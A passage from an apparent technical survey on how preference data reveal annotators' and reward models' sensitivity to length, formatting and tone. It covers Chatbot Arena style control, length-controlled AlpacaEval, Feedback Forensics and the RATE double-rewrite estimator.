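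Each effect is a change in win rate. It equals a response's chance of winning when it shows more of the feature than its rival, minus its chance when it shows less, with length held constant. The two chances add up to about 100%, so a change of +19% means that the response with more of the feature wins about 59.5% of the time.

In 45% of Chatbot Arena pairs, the two responses differed in their use of Markdown formatting, a simple notation for headings, lists and bold text. Formatting mattered more on Community Alignment, a dataset in which one model wrote four answers to each prompt. Using paragraphs instead of a list changed the win rate there by −48%, so the response in paragraphs won only about 26% of the time.

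The regression controls for word count, so these effects are not just a preference for length. But it includes no other features, so the estimates for formatting also include the effects of anything that tends to accompany it, such as clearer organization or more practical advice. The annotators' written explanations suggest that formatting itself influenced at least some choices. One annotator preferred a plan for a bicycle tour because the list made the route easier to read and understand, and clarity is itself a plausible principle.

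Annotators disagreed about lists more than about any other feature. Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of Community Alignment annotators prefer paragraphs, although annotators on average strongly prefer lists.

On Chatbot Arena, the discovered features achieved 93% of a trained reward model's improvement over chance, so a few differences that people can name predict almost as well as the full model. On HH-RLHF, they achieved only 30%. Movva and colleagues removed prompts with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding questions, because correctness may dominate choices on those prompts and embeddings are unlikely to capture it. Their estimates for formatting therefore apply to open-ended requests.

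The choice of method affects whether formatting appears among the inferred principles. When the researchers ran Inverse Constitutional AI on the same Chatbot Arena data, none of the top ten principles mentioned Markdown formatting.

### A preference that looks like a value judgment

On Community Alignment, emphasizing environmental sustainability lowered the win rate by 34%. This may not be because the annotators cared little about the environment, since 75% of them described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning and the examples suggest another explanation.

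Movva and colleagues conclude that annotators rejected answers that brought up sustainability mostly because those answers were irrelevant. The dataset's creators had told the model to produce answers with diverse values, and it sometimes added sustainability to requests that had nothing to do with it. When one user asked for outfit ideas for a formal event, the rejected response recommended renting clothes or buying them second-hand to protect the environment. When another user wanted help building a first website, the rejected response began with the website's environmental impact.

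Relevance is the omitted variable, and the sustainability feature absorbed the penalty for irrelevance. The same can happen to any principle that a model tends to apply where it isn't relevant. A reward model trained on these pairs might penalize sustainability even when a user asks about it.

The researchers reached this explanation by reading examples and did not test it with a regression that included relevance. Annotators' values probably contribute too, because the size of the effect varied significantly with their politics and country.

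### Verbosity, formatting and confidence across datasets

*Feedback Forensics* applies one fixed list of 40 traits to several datasets, which makes their results easier to compare. For each pair, a language model (Gemini 2.5 Flash) marks which response shows more of a trait, or that neither does. The toolkit then calculates

strength = κ × relevance

Relevance is the share of pairs in which the model marked a difference. Cohen's kappa (κ) measures how much the model's marks agree with people's choices beyond chance. With chance agreement set at 50%, κ equals twice the agreement rate minus one. If people choose the more verbose response 58% of the time, κ is 0.16.

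| The preferred response… | Chatbot Arena | MultiPref | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| is more verbose | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| has more structured formatting | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| uses more bold and italic text | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| makes more confident statements | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| is more factually correct | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| is more polite | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| uses more formal language | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.17 |

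(MultiPref is a dataset in which two experts, two non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo judged each pair. The column combines the human votes.)

A strength score can be low because a trait predicts choices poorly or because it rarely differs between responses. Verbosity scores higher than factual correctness on Chatbot Arena mainly because 96% of pairs differed in verbosity and only 30% in correctness. Among pairs that differed on the trait in question, the more correct response won about 68% of the time and the more verbose one about 58%. Formatting likewise scores low on PRISM mainly because only 20% of pairs differed in structure. When they did, the better-structured response won about 73% of the time.

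Confidence had a positive score in all three datasets. On Chatbot Arena, when two responses differed in confidence, the more confident one won about 61% of the time. Confident answers may be correct more often, or they may only seem to be, as Hosking and colleagues found for an assertive tone. The scores can't distinguish between these explanations because the toolkit tests each trait separately.

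In MultiPref, experts, non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo judged the same responses. Verbosity had a strength of 0.30 to 0.32 for experts, 0.37 for non-experts and 0.38 for GPT-4 Turbo. *Feedback Forensics* suggests that non-experts and the language model may rely on simpler rules of thumb. This fits the idea that people who are less able to check an answer use length as a cue, but the gap between experts and non-experts is small. Experts preferred the more verbose response in about 66% of their choices, and non-experts in about 69%.

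Within Chatbot Arena, the preference also depended on the writing task:

| The preferred response… | Professional emails | Résumés and cover letters | Song lyrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| is more verbose | −0.03 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| is more concise | 0.10 | −0.06 | −0.12 |
| has more structured formatting | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| uses more formal language | −0.08 | 0.14 | 0.00 |

Some Chatbot Arena users want a short email and others want a full song, so a single length weight averaged over both would be too high for the emails and too low for the songs.

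Even modest preferences like these matter if developers train models to win votes. In spring 2025, Meta publicly released Llama 4 Maverick while a different, experimental version appeared on Chatbot Arena. *Feedback Forensics* compared the two versions' answers to the same prompts. The experimental version's answers were more verbose (strength 0.97), used more bold and italic text (0.96) and had a more enthusiastic tone (0.95). In the Chatbot Arena votes from 2024, enthusiasm had a strength of only 0.03. A model's style can therefore go far beyond the preferences in the votes, though the comparison doesn't show why the two versions differed.

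### Tone changes direction between datasets

The effect of casual language changes sign between datasets. Based on the same kappa values, the more casual response won about 60% of the time on Chatbot Arena and about 35% on PRISM, among the minority of pairs that differed in casualness. Politeness had a strength of 0.15 on PRISM but almost none on Chatbot Arena.

Movva and colleagues found the same reversal with a different method. They had a language model mark the same features in 10,000 pairs from each dataset, then estimated each feature's effect with length held constant. An informal, expressive tone raised the win rate on Chatbot Arena but lowered it on PRISM more than any other feature did. Flippant jokes helped on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but hurt on HH-RLHF. A critical stance that stressed harms and negative consequences helped on Reddit but hurt on Community Alignment.

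These datasets differ in their judges, prompts and responses, so comparing them can't show which of these causes the difference in results. PRISM encouraged conversations about values and controversial topics, where a joke may be out of place. Chatbot Arena's visitors choose their own topics, and some ask for something funny. A weight on tone might therefore measure whether the tone suits the request, which is closer to a principle than to a stylistic preference.

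Some aspects of tone hardly mattered in either direction. In the PRISM regression, positive sentiment and validation phrases had weights close to zero. Emojis had a strength of 0.00 in all three datasets that *Feedback Forensics* examined, where responses rarely differed in emoji use.

These reversals can cancel out when developers combine datasets. If half the training pairs favor informality and half penalize it, tone may appear to have no effect on the reward model's scores, even though both groups of judges cared about it. A reward model that takes the prompt as input could in principle learn when each tone is suitable, but a regression with one weight per feature cannot.

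### Attributes that rise and fall together

Ratings of different attributes are also correlated. Using PRISM data, Chen and colleagues averaged participants' ratings of each of the 21 models on seven attributes, including factuality, creativity and safety. Across models, the average correlation between pairs of attributes was 0.92, so a model that seemed factual usually seemed creative and safe as well.

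That is well above the 0.63 between truthfulness and instruction following in UltraFeedback, but the figures aren't directly comparable. Averaging over many responses removes random variation and usually raises correlations, and PRISM participants gave these ratings only to the responses they had chosen. Still, a correlation of 0.92 would multiply the sampling variance of a weight by about 6.5, a severe loss of precision with only 21 models to compare.

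The attributes were not interchangeable, however. After the researchers subtracted each model's overall perceived quality, the remaining differences were moderately consistent between separate halves of the participants, with correlations from 0.40 to 0.72. Participants' stated priorities also remained linked to the models they rated highly. Perceived factuality therefore contains some distinct information, along with a large share of general approval.

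On Chatbot Arena, the language model in *Feedback Forensics* tended to mark the same response in a pair as more factually correct, more verbose, better structured and more confident. Longer answers may be more correct, or the model may overrate their correctness.

A small check suggests that the model's labels are less reliable for factual correctness than for style. One of the toolkit's creators labeled 100 pairs by hand without seeing the model's answers. When both found a difference, they picked the same response 90% of the time for verbosity, 88% for structured formatting, 80% for confidence and 61% for factual correctness. A regression on such labels would therefore tend to shift credit from correctness to verbosity, which is measured more accurately.

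### Data in which length made no difference

Not every dataset shows a preference for length. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) collected five answers to each of about 5,200 instructions. People compared 500 pairs of these answers, and GPT-3.5 Turbo compared more than 46,000. In both sets of comparisons, the preferred and rejected answers had about the same length and number of unique words on average.

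This may be because the answers differed too little in length to reveal a preference. All of them came from one small model, Alpaca-7B, with a low limit on length.

Limited variation may not be the whole explanation, because PRISM also capped response length, and its same-model pairs still showed a positive weight on length. But the PRISM regression held relevance and coherence constant, whereas Bansal and colleagues compared simple averages. If the longer Alpaca answers were often repetitive or off-topic, those faults could have canceled out a preference for length. The human sample, unlike the GPT-3.5 Turbo sample, was also too small to detect a weak effect. With 500 pairs, the standard error of a win rate is about 2.2 percentage points, so a true win rate of 52% for longer answers would be hard to distinguish from chance.

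The same study found that annotators' preferences depended on how they were asked. Annotators rated some responses individually from 1 to 7 and compared the same responses in pairs. The two methods gave different results for 58% of the human comparisons, counting a tie under only one method as a disagreement. In one case the researchers examined, annotators gave the denser response a higher rating but chose the more accurate one when they saw the two together. PRISM collects ratings and Chatbot Arena collects direct choices, which could explain some of the difference between their results on length and style.

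## Scoring with length and style held constant

Length control estimates which response people would prefer if the two were equally long, and style control does the same for formatting or tone. Researchers add the difference in length or style to the preference regression, fit it to the recorded choices, and then predict the choices with that difference set to zero. They developed the method to rank AI models, but it can also estimate principle weights.

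Suppose a regression gives the log-odds of model A beating model B as −0.4 + 0.8·L, where L is how much longer A's answer is than B's, in standard deviations. If A's answers are typically one standard deviation longer, the log-odds are 0.4 and A wins about 60% of comparisons. If the answers are equally long, L is zero, the log-odds are −0.4, and A's predicted win rate is about 40%.

### From Reddit summaries to AlpacaEval

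Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used this procedure on summaries of Reddit posts in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. The OpenAI language models they had trained on people's comparisons had learned to write longer summaries than the Reddit users' own. To see how much of the models' success came from length, they fitted a logistic regression on who wrote each summary and the logarithm of the ratio of the two lengths, which is zero when the lengths are equal.

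With the log ratio of lengths set to zero, the preference for the largest model's summaries over the users' own fell by about 5 percentage points, to roughly 65%. Length also explained about a third of that model's advantage over a model of the same size trained only to imitate human summaries.

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, applied the idea to a language-model judge. AlpacaEval gives a model 805 instructions, and GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model, which is also GPT-4 Turbo. The raw score is the model's average chance of winning. Because developers could raise that score just by making a model wordier, the researchers fitted this regression for each model m against the baseline b:

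log-odds(m beats b) = (θ_m − θ_b) + φ_m·tanh(d/σ) + (ψ_m − ψ_b)·γ_x

- θ_m − θ_b is the difference in general strength between the two models.
- φ_m·tanh(d/σ) is the effect of length. Here d is the difference in length, σ is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ_m is the strength of the effect for this model. The tanh function makes extra length count for less and less: it equals 0.76 at one standard deviation and 0.96 at two, and it never exceeds 1.
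- (ψ_m − ψ_b)·γ_x adjusts for the instruction. γ_x is the difficulty of instruction x for the baseline, and the ψ terms allow that difficulty to matter more for some models than for others.

To get the length-controlled win rate, the researchers drop the middle term, convert the remaining log-odds to probabilities and average them over the instructions. They estimate γ_x once from all the models and the other terms separately for each model, so adding a model to the leaderboard doesn't change older scores.

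Length control made the benchmark harder to manipulate. When the researchers told the baseline model to be concise or to give as much detail as possible, its raw win rate against its own standard answers ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%. Length control narrowed the range to 41.9% to 51.6%. The remaining gap may reflect a real difference in quality, since an instruction to be concise may also remove useful content. Length control also raised an older version of GPT-4, whose answers were a little over half as long as the baseline's, 20 places on the leaderboard.

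Adjusting AlpacaEval for length raised its rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, though the increase was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). Chatbot Arena didn't yet adjust its ranking for length, so the benchmark moved closer to human votes that still included people's preference for longer answers. GPT-4 Turbo may have favored length more than the human voters did, in which case removing its preference would improve the match. Later in 2024, Chatbot Arena adopted the same kind of regression for its human votes and cited AlpacaEval's version as a precedent.

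### Style control on Chatbot Arena

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced the change. LMSYS was the research group then running Chatbot Arena, which has since become a company called LMArena and later Arena. Its regression gives each model a strength, β, and adds four differences between the responses: length in tokens (the words and word fragments that language models process), and the numbers of Markdown headers, lists and bold elements. It measures each difference relative to the total:

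(feature of A − feature of B) / (feature of A + feature of B)

Responses of 500 and 520 tokens therefore differ by only 0.02, whereas responses of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. LMSYS then normalized the four features so that it could compare their coefficients:

| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and Markdown | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
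| Markdown only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Length had by far the largest coefficient. Assuming the coefficients are per standard deviation, a response that leads by one standard deviation in length and ties on everything else has a 56% chance of winning. The same lead in lists gives it less than a 51% chance.

Adding length to the regression cut the coefficient on lists by almost three quarters, while adding Markdown barely changed the coefficient on length. Most of the apparent appeal of lists was therefore associated with length. This helps explain why *Feedback Forensics*, which tested each trait separately, found formatting and verbosity about equally strong on Chatbot Arena.

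Controlling for style changed the ranking considerably:

| Model | No control | Length only | Markdown only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

Claude 3 Opus gained more from the Markdown control than from the length control, even though length had the larger coefficient. The size of a model's adjustment depends on both the coefficient and how far the model's usual style differs from its rivals'. The Markdown-only regression also attributes some of the effect of length to formatting.

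In April 2025, Chen, Chiang and colleagues, in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, added the number of emojis and a measure of tone. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, sorted the responses into five categories from very negative to very positive. The researchers fitted the regression with and without the original style features:

| Feature | All features | Emojis and tone only |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.2381 | – |
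| Headers | 0.0290 | – |
| Lists | 0.0201 | – |
| Bold | 0.0135 | – |
| Emojis | −0.0039 | −0.0048 |
| Very positive tone | 0.0285 | 0.0419 |
| Positive tone | 0.0146 | 0.0262 |
| Neutral tone | −0.0258 | −0.0463 |
| Negative tone | −0.0428 | −0.0516 |
| Very negative tone | −0.0034 | 0.0008 |

Length still had the largest effect, and emojis had almost none once the regression included tone. Including length and formatting reduced the coefficient on a very positive tone by about a third, so some of the apparent preference for enthusiasm came from the length and formatting that accompany it. Grok-3 and the experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.7 rose.

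A single coefficient for each tone also hides differences between requests. Very negative responses beat neutral ones 54% of the time and beat mildly negative ones 65%. Chen, Chiang and colleagues attribute this to users who ask for insults with prompts such as "Roast me".

### How Arena uses style control today

Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control. The style-controlled text ranking was the default view in October 2026, according to LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*, a page that tracks the scores. The method is still a Bradley-Terry model with additional features, according to Arena's *FAQ*. LMArena (2025) found that the style coefficients were fairly stable over time in data from April to July 2025.

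The search ranking has been an exception. In August 2025, Arena made the version without style control the default because, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, style affected votes on search answers differently from votes in ordinary chat, and the company wanted to study those effects first.

Arena also uses the regression to correct for biases unrelated to style. In 2026 it began turning some ordinary chats into comparisons between two models. Voters in these comparisons favored the response on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies. In May, Arena added a feature to the regression for each bias.

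Arena also has a factuality option, which users must switch on. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) says that this option and style control both address the worry that people will choose an inaccurate response because it is well presented. Style control estimates how much presentation influences votes. The factuality option extracts claims that can be checked on the web, estimates the probability that each is true, and compares the two responses' averages. The result counts for 25% of a model's score.

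This is close to adding a principle score for accuracy, but length affects that score too. A response with one safe claim can have a higher average accuracy than a long, useful response in which 90% of the claims are true. Arena gives this as a reason not to rank models on factuality alone.

### Comparing responses of similar length

Researchers can also group or match responses by length instead of modeling its effect. The length-balanced win rate, which Dubois and colleagues compared with their regression, averages the win rate for answers longer than the baseline's with the win rate for shorter ones. It needs enough answers in both groups. If 800 of 805 answers are shorter than the baseline's and lose, while the other five are longer and win, the balanced win rate is 50% because each group counts for half.

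To test this weakness, Dubois and colleagues truncated GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The balanced win rate rose by 40.8 percentage points. Their own regression, when unrestricted, was also vulnerable: it attributed the truncated answers' losses to length and predicted a win rate of 25.9% at equal length, although the raw win rate was 3.7%. They therefore penalized large length coefficients, so that the regression attributes poor results to the model first. The penalty reduced the predicted win rate to 12.2%.

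AdapAlpaca, which Hu, Song and colleagues proposed in 2024, pairs each answer with a reference answer from the same length range before the judge compares them.

The method divides quality into desirability and information mass. Desirability covers qualities that don't depend on length, such as correctness and consistency. Information mass is the amount of information in a response, which tends to increase with length. On this account, judges favor longer responses because they usually contain more information. Matching the responses' lengths makes their amounts of information more similar, so desirability has more influence on the result.

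Matching avoids assuming a formula for the effect of length. However, a short reference answer leaves out material that a long one includes, so the standard of comparison varies between length ranges.

The distinction also matters for principle weights. Honesty falls mostly under desirability and thoroughness mostly under information mass, so holding length constant removes much more of the variation in thoroughness than in honesty.

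### Applying the control to principle weights

To estimate principle weights, researchers replace the models' strengths with differences in principle scores and keep the style features:

log-odds(A preferred to B) = (weighted differences in principle scores) + γ₁·(length difference) + γ₂·(list difference) + …

The principle weights are now estimated with length and lists held constant. Setting the style differences to zero doesn't change the weights, because the terms are additive. Researchers need that step only if they also want to predict how often a response would beat another of equal length and style.

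Go and colleagues and Movva and colleagues already included length in their regressions in this way.

A constructed example shows how much the control can change the conclusions. Suppose people care about three principles: be thorough, be honest and get to the point. They also like length and lists for their own sake. The setup is otherwise the same as in the earlier examples, with accurate scores. The three principle scores are uncorrelated with one another, but they have these correlations with the surface features:

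| | Length | Lists |
|---|---|---|
| Be thorough | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Be honest | 0 | 0 |
| Get to the point | −0.40 | −0.08 |

Length and lists have a correlation of 0.44 with each other. The fitted weights depend on which surface features the researcher includes:

| | No control | Length | Length and lists (true weights) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be thorough | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Be honest | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
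| Get to the point | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Length | – | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Lists | – | – | 0.30 |

Without any control, thoroughness appears to be the most important principle and getting to the point hardly matters. With both controls, thoroughness has the smallest weight of the three. The weight on honesty never changes, because honest responses in this example are no longer than dishonest ones and contain no more lists.

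Controlling for length alone lowers the inferred weight of thoroughness from 0.56 to 0.22. This is still more than twice the true weight, because thorough responses contain more lists even when length is equal. A researcher who stopped there might assume that the problem was solved.

With real preference data, the true weights are unknown, and both noisy scores and the rescaling of logistic weights complicate the comparison between columns.

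### Choosing how to measure the length difference

The result also depends on how the regression measures the difference in length. In the table below, the middle column shows Arena's measure before normalization, and the last column uses AlpacaEval's formula with a standard deviation of 300 tokens, chosen for illustration.

| Lengths in tokens | Log ratio (Stiennon and colleagues) | Relative difference (Arena) | tanh of the difference (AlpacaEval) |
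|---|---|---|---|
| 40 and 20 | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| 520 and 500 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| 800 and 200 | 1.39 | 0.60 | 0.96 |

The relative difference equals the tanh of half the log ratio. Both measures depend only on proportions, so they treat the first two pairs very differently. AlpacaEval's measure depends on the absolute difference, so it treats those pairs alike.

None of the three can represent an ideal length. Suppose readers want about 200 words. Lengthening a response from 100 to 200 words helps it, and lengthening it from 200 to 400 hurts it, but both changes have the same log ratio. The two effects can cancel out and leave a length coefficient near zero, even though readers care a lot about length. A principle whose scores tend to be highest near 200 words would then receive some of the weight that belongs to length.

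Researchers can reduce this problem by dividing the responses into length ranges or fitting a curve. They can also estimate separate coefficients for different kinds of request, since the effect may change direction, as it did between song lyrics and professional emails on Chatbot Arena.

### Predicting choices between responses that rarely occur

Setting the length difference to zero is safe only if the data contain pairs of similar length. In the Reddit task, the 48-token limit kept lengths fairly close. Stiennon and colleagues also tested their models on news articles, where people rated each summary from 1 to 7 and lengths varied much more.

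The largest model trained on human feedback wrote news summaries averaging 175 characters, with a standard deviation of 30, and received an average rating of 5.25. Among its summaries, each additional 100 characters was associated with a rating 0.87 points higher. T5, a model trained on news summaries, averaged 316 characters and a rating of 5.92. Extending the first model's trend to 316 characters predicts a rating of about 6.48, well above T5's. But 316 characters is 4.7 standard deviations above the first model's average length, so the prediction assumes the trend stays linear far beyond nearly all of the data.

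The human-written reference summaries give a reason to doubt that it would. They averaged 314 characters, and each additional 100 characters was associated with a gain of only 0.14 points. The effect of length may shrink as summaries get longer, or it may differ between writers for other reasons.

When a principle is strongly correlated with length, its weight depends on similar predictions. If differences in thoroughness and length are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.6, then among pairs whose thoroughness differs by two standard deviations, about 3% differ in length by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. At a correlation of 0.9, about 1 in 24,000 do. The data then contain almost no examples for checking the regression's prediction about large differences in thoroughness between responses of nearly equal length.

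A simple test is to refit the regression using only pairs of similar length. If the principle weights change a lot, the original estimates probably depended on the assumed shape of the length effect. But these pairs may also involve different kinds of prompts than the full set, so a change alone doesn't identify the cause.

### Features missing from the regression

A regression can control only for features that someone thought to include, and some of these aren't in the text. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a ranking based on comparisons that users make during ordinary chats. The ranking controls for length, Markdown, and how long each response takes to load.

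Users tended to prefer the slower response. Scale AI suggests that they may associate a longer wait with a more thorough answer, but says that unobserved confounders could also explain the pattern. The version of Claude Opus 4.1 that reasons at length before answering fell from second place to seventh with a control for loading time alone, and to third with all three controls. Researchers could not detect this effect in a preference dataset that contains only prompts, responses and labels.

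Omitting measures of quality from the regression causes a different error. LMSYS notes that its analysis is observational, and that explaining reasoning step by step may make an answer both longer and better. The length coefficient then includes part of the effect of better content. Suppose that part is 0.1 of the 0.249 coefficient. For each standard deviation of additional length, style control would subtract 0.1 too much from the model's log-odds, or about 2.5 percentage points in an even contest.

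As with the PRISM ratings, including each model's identity doesn't solve this, because it accounts only for a model's average quality.

LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomized trials of length and Markdown. If researchers assigned the length of a response at random, without changing its content, length would no longer be related to quality, so they could directly measure how length affects votes.

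## Measuring one attribute at a time with rewritten responses

Rewriting responses comes close to the randomized trial that LMSYS hoped to run. A researcher takes a response, changes one attribute, such as its length, and has a person or a model score both versions. The two versions form a counterfactual pair, meaning they are supposed to differ only in that attribute, so topic, accuracy and other features can't explain a difference in the scores. This includes features that nobody thought to measure, which a regression can't control for.

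Shin and Sala (2026), in *VoirDire*, prove a version of this point for panels of language-model judges. Suppose quality and length are independent and normally distributed, each with variance 1. If one judge's score is quality plus length and the other's is quality minus length, the two scores are uncorrelated and each has variance 2. The scores would have the same distribution if the first judge's score were √2 times quality and the second's were √2 times length, so a researcher who sees only the scores cannot distinguish the two cases, no matter how many scores there are. The researcher can distinguish them by lengthening some answers without changing their quality, because this changes both judges' scores in the first case but only the second judge's in the second.

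### RATE: rewriting twice

Language models told to change one attribute of a text rarely change only that attribute. When GPT-4o rewrites a movie review to make it more positive, it usually corrects the spelling too. This off-target change may also affect a reward model's score.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, developed a way to remove its influence. They consider an attribute that a response either has or lacks, and they want to know its average treatment effect on the reward, R:

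ATE = average of R(response with the attribute) − R(same response without it)

The data contain only one of the two versions of each response. The naive estimator therefore takes the average reward of all responses that have the attribute and subtracts the average reward of those that lack it. This mixes the attribute's effect with that of everything correlated with it. The other two estimators use rewrites. Re(y, 1) is a rewrite of response y that has the attribute, and Re(y, 0) is one that lacks it:

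| Estimator | If y has the attribute | If y lacks the attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Single rewrite | R(y) − R(Re(y, 0)) | R(Re(y, 1)) − R(y) |
| Double rewrite (RATE) | R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0)) | R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0)) |

The double rewrite changes the attribute in a response and then changes it back. It compares the rewards of the two rewrites and does not use the original response's reward, so both texts have been through the rewriter.

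Averaging the middle column gives the effect on the treated (ATT), which for length is how much long responses gain from being long. Averaging the last column gives the effect on the untreated (ATU), which is how much short responses would gain from being long. The ATE weights the two by how common each kind of response is. If long responses gain 0.2 from their length and short ones would gain 0.8, the same reward model has an ATE of 0.35 in a dataset where 75% of responses are long and 0.65 in one where 25% are long.

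### How the errors cancel

In one test, Reber and colleagues measured the effect of an attribute that should have none, whether a movie review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that started with a vowel. One of these began "It wsa great to see smoe" and received a reward of −7.6. GPT-4o dropped the first two words so that the review began with "Great", and it also fixed the typos. The reward rose to −5.6 and stayed there when GPT-4o put "It was" back at the start.

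single rewrite: −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0

double rewrite: −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0

As the researchers increased the share of misspelled words, the naive and single-rewrite estimates became more negative, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

Changes of content can cancel too. To make another review start with a vowel, GPT-4o changed "My girlfriend" to "An ex-girlfriend", and when it reversed the rewrite, it wrote "My ex-girlfriend". The double rewrite compares these two versions, which both say "ex-girlfriend".

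A single rewrite doesn't always distort the ATE. If rewriting raises every response's reward by 0.3, the ATT is 0.3 too low and the ATU is 0.3 too high, and these errors cancel when equal numbers of responses have and lack the attribute. In the vowel test, the errors couldn't cancel because only one group had typos to fix.

The correction can also be large for length. One answer about video games began in lower case with a repeated word, and ArmoRM, an open reward model, scored it 0.117. GPT-4o's longer version was also more polished and scored 0.155. GPT-4o then shortened that version, and the result scored 0.147. The estimated effect of length is 0.038 with a single rewrite but only 0.007 with a double rewrite. Over the eight randomly chosen length examples that the paper prints from this dataset, the single-rewrite difference averages 0.019 and the double-rewrite difference 0.002. Eight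 examples are too few for a reliable estimate, but they show how much of an apparent length effect can come from polishing.

The double rewrite works under two assumptions. The first is that off-target changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, so GPT-4o must be as likely to fix typos when it adds the attribute as when it removes it. The second is that the reward is a sum of two parts:

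R = f(W, Z) + g(ξ)

W is the attribute (1 or 0), Z is everything that rewriting leaves alone, such as the topic, and ξ is everything it may change by accident, such as spelling. For a response that has the attribute, the double-rewrite difference is

[f(1, Z) + g(ξ₂)] − [f(0, Z) + g(ξ₁)]

where ξ₁ and ξ₂ are the accidental features after the first and second rewrites. The first assumption means that they come from the same distribution, so the two g terms are equal on average and cancel. What remains is f(1, Z) − f(0, Z), the effect of the attribute. Reber and colleagues prove that the estimates are then unbiased, and that their error shrinks with the square root of the number of responses. They present the theorem as proof that the method can work under some conditions, and make no claim that real rewriters always meet them.

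### When the errors don't cancel

Making a response more thorough nearly always makes it longer, and making it less thorough makes it shorter, so the change in length depends on the direction of the rewrite. This violates the first assumption.

Suppose a reward model gives 0.2 for each unit of thoroughness, 0.8 for each unit of length and 0.3 for correct spelling. Each unit of thoroughness adds 0.6 units of length, and the rewriter always fixes the spelling:

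| Version | Thoroughness | Length | Correct spelling | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 0.6 | No | 0.68 |
| Rewritten to be less thorough | 0 | 0 | Yes | 0.30 |
| Rewritten to be thorough again | 1 | 0.6 | Yes | 0.98 |

The double rewrite gives 0.98 − 0.30 = 0.68. This cancels the effect of spelling but not of length, and the result matches the regression that omitted length. A researcher who wants the direct effect of 0.2 rather than this total effect has to tell the rewriter to keep the length fixed, then check the word counts. Even then, the rewriter can add detail only by writing more densely or cutting something else.

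One of the examples printed in *RATE* has a similar problem with sentiment. To make a response negative, GPT-4o turned a list of what a criminal justice degree "is able to" do into a list of what it "is unable to" do. ArmoRM's reward fell from 0.107 to 0.039, then returned to 0.109 when GPT-4o reversed the change. The reward model may have penalized the negative tone or the fact that the list was now false. A second rewrite can't separate these explanations, because it makes the list both positive and true again.

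The second assumption fails when an off-target change alters the effect of the attribute. If detail raises a reward model's score more in well-spelled text, RATE measures that larger effect, even if most of the original responses contain typos.

Errors can also build up with each rewrite. If every pass makes the prose a little smoother, the text rewritten twice keeps an advantage. *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026), a study of language models that review scientific papers, avoids this by comparing two rewrites of the same original that push an attribute in opposite directions, so each text is rewritten once. Thoroughness and length still change together with this method.

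Collecting more pairs won't remove any of these errors. Shin and Sala's bound on the error of their own estimates has one term for sampling error, which shrinks as pairs are added, and another for systematic error, which does not. Researchers therefore have to check the rewrites. Some checks are automatic. *DynaCF* (2026) discards rewrites that share too few words with the original and, for some kinds of text, those that change its numbers. Reading examples catches other failures. When Reber and colleagues asked GPT-4o for negative versions of neutral questions, it produced one about folding clothes so that they were "annoyingly the same size".

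Researchers must also choose which attributes to test. He, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *RewardExplainer* that preset attributes can be too coarse and can miss preferences that nobody listed. They have a language model read two responses and propose specific behaviors that might explain the difference in reward. A rewriter then adds each behavior to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one. A proposal passes only if adding the behavior raises the reward and removing it lowers the reward. If the rewriter improved every response it edited, proposals would pass the first test too easily but would tend to fail the second.

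Across three reward models, 35% to 38% of GPT-4o's proposed explanations passed both tests. Models that He and colleagues trained on the results of such tests did better, at 38% to 48%, but most of their explanations still failed. A plausible explanation of why one response scored higher than another is therefore weak evidence until someone tests it.

### What RATE found about length, helpfulness and complexity

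Reber and colleagues ran two more tests in which they knew roughly what the answer should be. In the first, they treated a sentiment classifier as a reward model and measured the effect of length, which should be close to zero. They selected movie reviews so that long ones were increasingly likely to be positive. As this correlation grew, the naive estimate rose, the single-rewrite estimate stayed small but drifted downward, and the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

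The second test measured the effect of helpfulness on ArmoRM's rewards, using responses that people had rated for several qualities. The true effect should be positive and should not depend on which responses the researchers select. As they made helpful responses more likely to be complex, the naive estimate grew, while both rewrite estimates stayed nearly constant, with the double rewrite varying less.

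Reber and colleagues then applied RATE to several leading reward models without manipulating the data. The naive estimates were much larger than the RATE estimates for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller for sentiment. They suggest that the well-known "length bias" of reward models may be mainly an artifact of naive evaluation.

OffsetBias retrained an open reward model, FsfairX, to reduce several biases, including one toward length. By the naive measure, the retraining greatly weakened the effect of length, but RATE showed a smaller improvement and suggested that the new model may penalize complexity.

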